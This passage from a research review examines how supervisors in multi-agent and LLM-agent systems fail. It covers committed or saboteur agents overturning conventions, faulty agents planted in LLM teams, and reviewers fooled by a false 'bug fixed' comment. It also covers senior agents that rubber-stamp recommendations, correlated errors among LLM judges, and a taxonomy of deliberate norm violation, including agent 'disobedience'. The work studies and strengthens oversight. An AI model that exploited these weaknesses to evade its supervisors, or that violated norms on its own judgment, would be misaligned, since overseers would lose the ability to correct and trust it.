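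This doesn't explain why the population moved on to *c* instead of stopping at *b*. The optimistic bonus probably helped, because the best-connected agents often meet one another and can report payoffs of 10 for *c*. Grouping agents by degree would also have put many of them under the same few supervisors, where their reports had more influence.

In games with more actions, late intervention failed to change the convention. An agent that doubts the convention has more alternatives to try in these games, and only one of them matches what the stubborn agents do, so the convention is harder for both saboteurs and reformers to change.

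An agent's position in the network also matters in populations of language models. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents choosing between two words, using response patterns taken from four language models. They measured what share of agents had to be committed to overturn an established word in at least half of the runs. On the network with the most unequal connections, the median share was 3% when the committed agents were the best connected, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they were the least connected.

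These populations had no supervisors, but a supervisor is linked to every member of its cluster, which makes it at least as attractive a target as a well-connected peer. The thresholds also vary greatly between models, so a designer can't assume that a threshold measured with one model will hold for another. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), where any agent could meet any other, the share of committed agents needed to change a convention ranged from 2% for one Llama model to 67% for another.

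### Faulty agents in language-model teams

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one worker in each team introduce subtle errors. They tested six existing systems on programming, mathematics, translation and text evaluation. Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical teams, 10.5% in flat teams and 23.7% in linear teams, where each agent passes its work to the next. The paper's conclusion gives larger drops for hierarchical teams (12.1% and 9.2% for two ways of introducing errors), so the exact sizes are uncertain. The three team structures ranked in the same order for both methods and both models tested.

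The researchers attribute the hierarchy's advantage to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of an answer and can reject a bad one. That agent protects against a faulty worker, but not necessarily against its own faults. A smaller programming test compared faulty workers with faulty agents that give instructions. The table shows the team's score, where lower is worse.

| System | Faulty worker | Faulty instructing agent |
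|---|---|---|
| Camel (flat) | 29.3 | 25.3 |
| MetaGPT (linear) | 26.8 | 22.0 |

Faulty instructions did more damage in both systems, but neither system is hierarchical under the study's classification. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a hierarchy performs when its top agent is faulty.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, came closer to testing this. They connected six agents to a central one and made six of the seven unreliable. On safety questions, 94% of the agents' final answers were correct when the reliable agent was in the centre, compared with 34% when an unreliable agent was there. On mathematics questions, the figures were 87% and 74%. The test used only ten questions of each kind, so the sizes of these gaps are very uncertain.

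When messages failed in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, flat teams completed 53.0% of tasks, compared with 3.2% for hierarchical teams. This only seems to contradict the finding that hierarchies are resilient, because the flat teams had a backup path for evidence. The hierarchy had a single worker, which sent its evidence to the supervisor along one path. The "flat" team was a chain of agents with an extra link that carried the worker's evidence straight to the final decision-maker, so a copy arrived even when the main message was lost. When the fault came before the worker had produced its evidence, the flat teams had almost no advantage.

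In both studies, the more resilient teams gave the final decision-maker more than one source of information. A supervisor with several workers can have this advantage, but one that depends on a single summary does not. Switching to the flat structure rescued 19% to 27% of failed runs, while switching models rescued at most 4.5%.

Huang and colleagues tested two remedies. A "challenger" instruction tells every agent to question the work it receives, and an "inspector" is an extra agent that reads and corrects every message. In a programming team with a linear structure, a faulty coder lowered the score from 76.2 to 43.3. The challenger instruction raised it to 70.7, the inspector to 74.4, and both together to 75.0. The inspector is a kind of supervisor, but the experiment never tested a faulty inspector. Reviewers can also be easy to fool. In one example, all six systems accepted incorrect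 code because a comment falsely said the bug was fixed.

### When the norm itself is wrong

Each of these remedies helps a supervisor promote its chosen behaviour more reliably, which does more harm if that behaviour is bad. Suppose conditions change so that agents earn 3 by coordinating on *b* but still earn 1 by coordinating on *a*. In a cluster of 16, two agents try *b*, happen to meet, and earn 3 each. Yu's supervisor counts 14 votes for *a* and sends out *a*. Although the two agents earned the most, they then count as losing and start to explore other actions.

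An HHLS supervisor would give *b* credit for its high payoff, but it couldn't detect harm that the payoffs don't measure, such as the harm to buyers when sellers learn to keep prices high. Neither supervisor checks why an agent deviated, so neither can distinguish a broken agent from a saboteur or from one that has information the supervisor lacks. Suspending a policy when it blocks the system's goal doesn't solve the problem either, because a bad norm may not block that goal.

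Slavkovik and colleagues propose an institution that collects the reasons for violations. In each case, it first determines which norms apply and whether the agent broke one. Then it checks the agent's reasons against the evidence and classifies the violation. Finally, it chooses a response. The table shows the four types of deliberate violation, which the researchers call disobedience.

| Type | Example | Response |
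|---|---|---|
| Direct violation | A driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to save time | Sanction, and audit the monitoring |
| Justified exception | The taxi speeds because its passenger has a medical emergency | Waive the sanction and keep the norm |
| Civil disobedience | Activists post banned images of breastfeeding to get the ban changed | Sanction, and record a reason for reform |
| Trolling | A rich owner's car always speeds to show that fines don't matter | Sanction, and keep the case out of the reform process |

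To count as civil disobedience, a violation must be public, and the agent must explain its objection to the norm and accept the sanction. Sanctioning protesters keeps the norm in force while somebody reviews it, and stops agents from escaping punishment just by claiming to protest. The institution also records a waived violation as a violation. If hundreds of emergency taxis need waivers, the records will show that the speed limit should have an explicit exception.

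The size of the sanction affects how much the institution learns from protests. Slavkovik and colleagues give an example in which an agent weighs its reasons for and against obeying a norm. The reasons against total 5 and the reasons for total 4, so the agent has to protest. If avoiding a ban weighed one point more, the totals would be equal and protest would be optional. A heavier sanction could therefore reduce the number of protests without improving the norm.

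The scheme would miss some useful dissent. Any deliberate violation that fits no other type counts as direct, so an agent that objects to a norm anonymously gets a sanction and leaves no record that could help reform the norm. Slavkovik and colleagues leave whistleblowing, which can be anonymous, outside their design, and they didn't build or test the system. Language models can easily write a plausible protest, and a sanction may mean little to them, so their accepting a sanction may be weak evidence that the protest is sincere.

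### Who checks the supervisor

One response is to add another supervisor above the first. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with eight language models in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* In one part of the study, an agent read a scientific paper and its reviews, then recommended accepting or rejecting it. A second agent received the recommendation and the same material, then made the final decision. The researchers wrote three vague reviews that argued against the paper's real outcome and one specific review that supported it.

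The final decision followed the vague majority in 48% of cases, with a range of 20% to 71% across models. Some of these decisions reflected the model's own reading of the paper, but the rate was 17 percentage points higher than when the same models saw only the paper. The second agent agreed with the first in 933 of 944 cases. When its prompt told it to override recommendations based on counting votes, the second agent still agreed in 891 of 939 cases, though the first agent followed the majority less often than before.

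The second level of review therefore provided almost no independent check. Asking the second agent to decide before it sees the recommendation might help, but Xie and colleagues didn't test that. Senior agents did much better when they could check a claim against a record. In simulated court cases, only 2.9% of rulings repeated a false fact that the researchers had planted in a lawyer's argument.

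A designer can instead divide authority among several supervisors of equal rank, which helps if one breaks down or an attacker takes control of one. A classical result in distributed computing shows that a group can reliably agree if fewer than a third of its members are faulty, so seven supervisors could tolerate two faulty ones. But supervisors built from similar models may all fail on the same case, which would exceed that limit.

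Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much this matters. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes in a panel as

k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With the measured correlation of 0.391, three judges are worth 1.7 independent votes and nine are worth 2.2. Even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. If the judges had made independent errors, a majority vote should have been right about 94% of the time.

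Mixing models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models were both wrong on one set of multiple-choice questions, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* reports that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their probes' errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose slightly.

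Giving supervisors different evidence and different powers probably helps more than adding votes. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) recommends varied oversight signals, more than one way to observe agents, and a clear separation of authority between supervisors. For example, one supervisor could read an agent's messages while another checks the state of the application, and neither could change the norms.

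Designers can also test supervisors directly. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* describes a test that doesn't require knowing the right answers. The tester asks a model to judge a claim and its opposite separately, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two supervisors each accept both claims, they share an error that their agreement would otherwise have hidden.

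The test can't detect a supervisor that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because the supervisor's answers are consistent. It also can't detect a supervisor that correctly applies a bad norm. Agents could expose some of these errors if they had a way to contest a supervisor's decisions. Slavkovik and colleagues acknowledge that their design implicitly treats the institution as infallible and leave appeals to future work.
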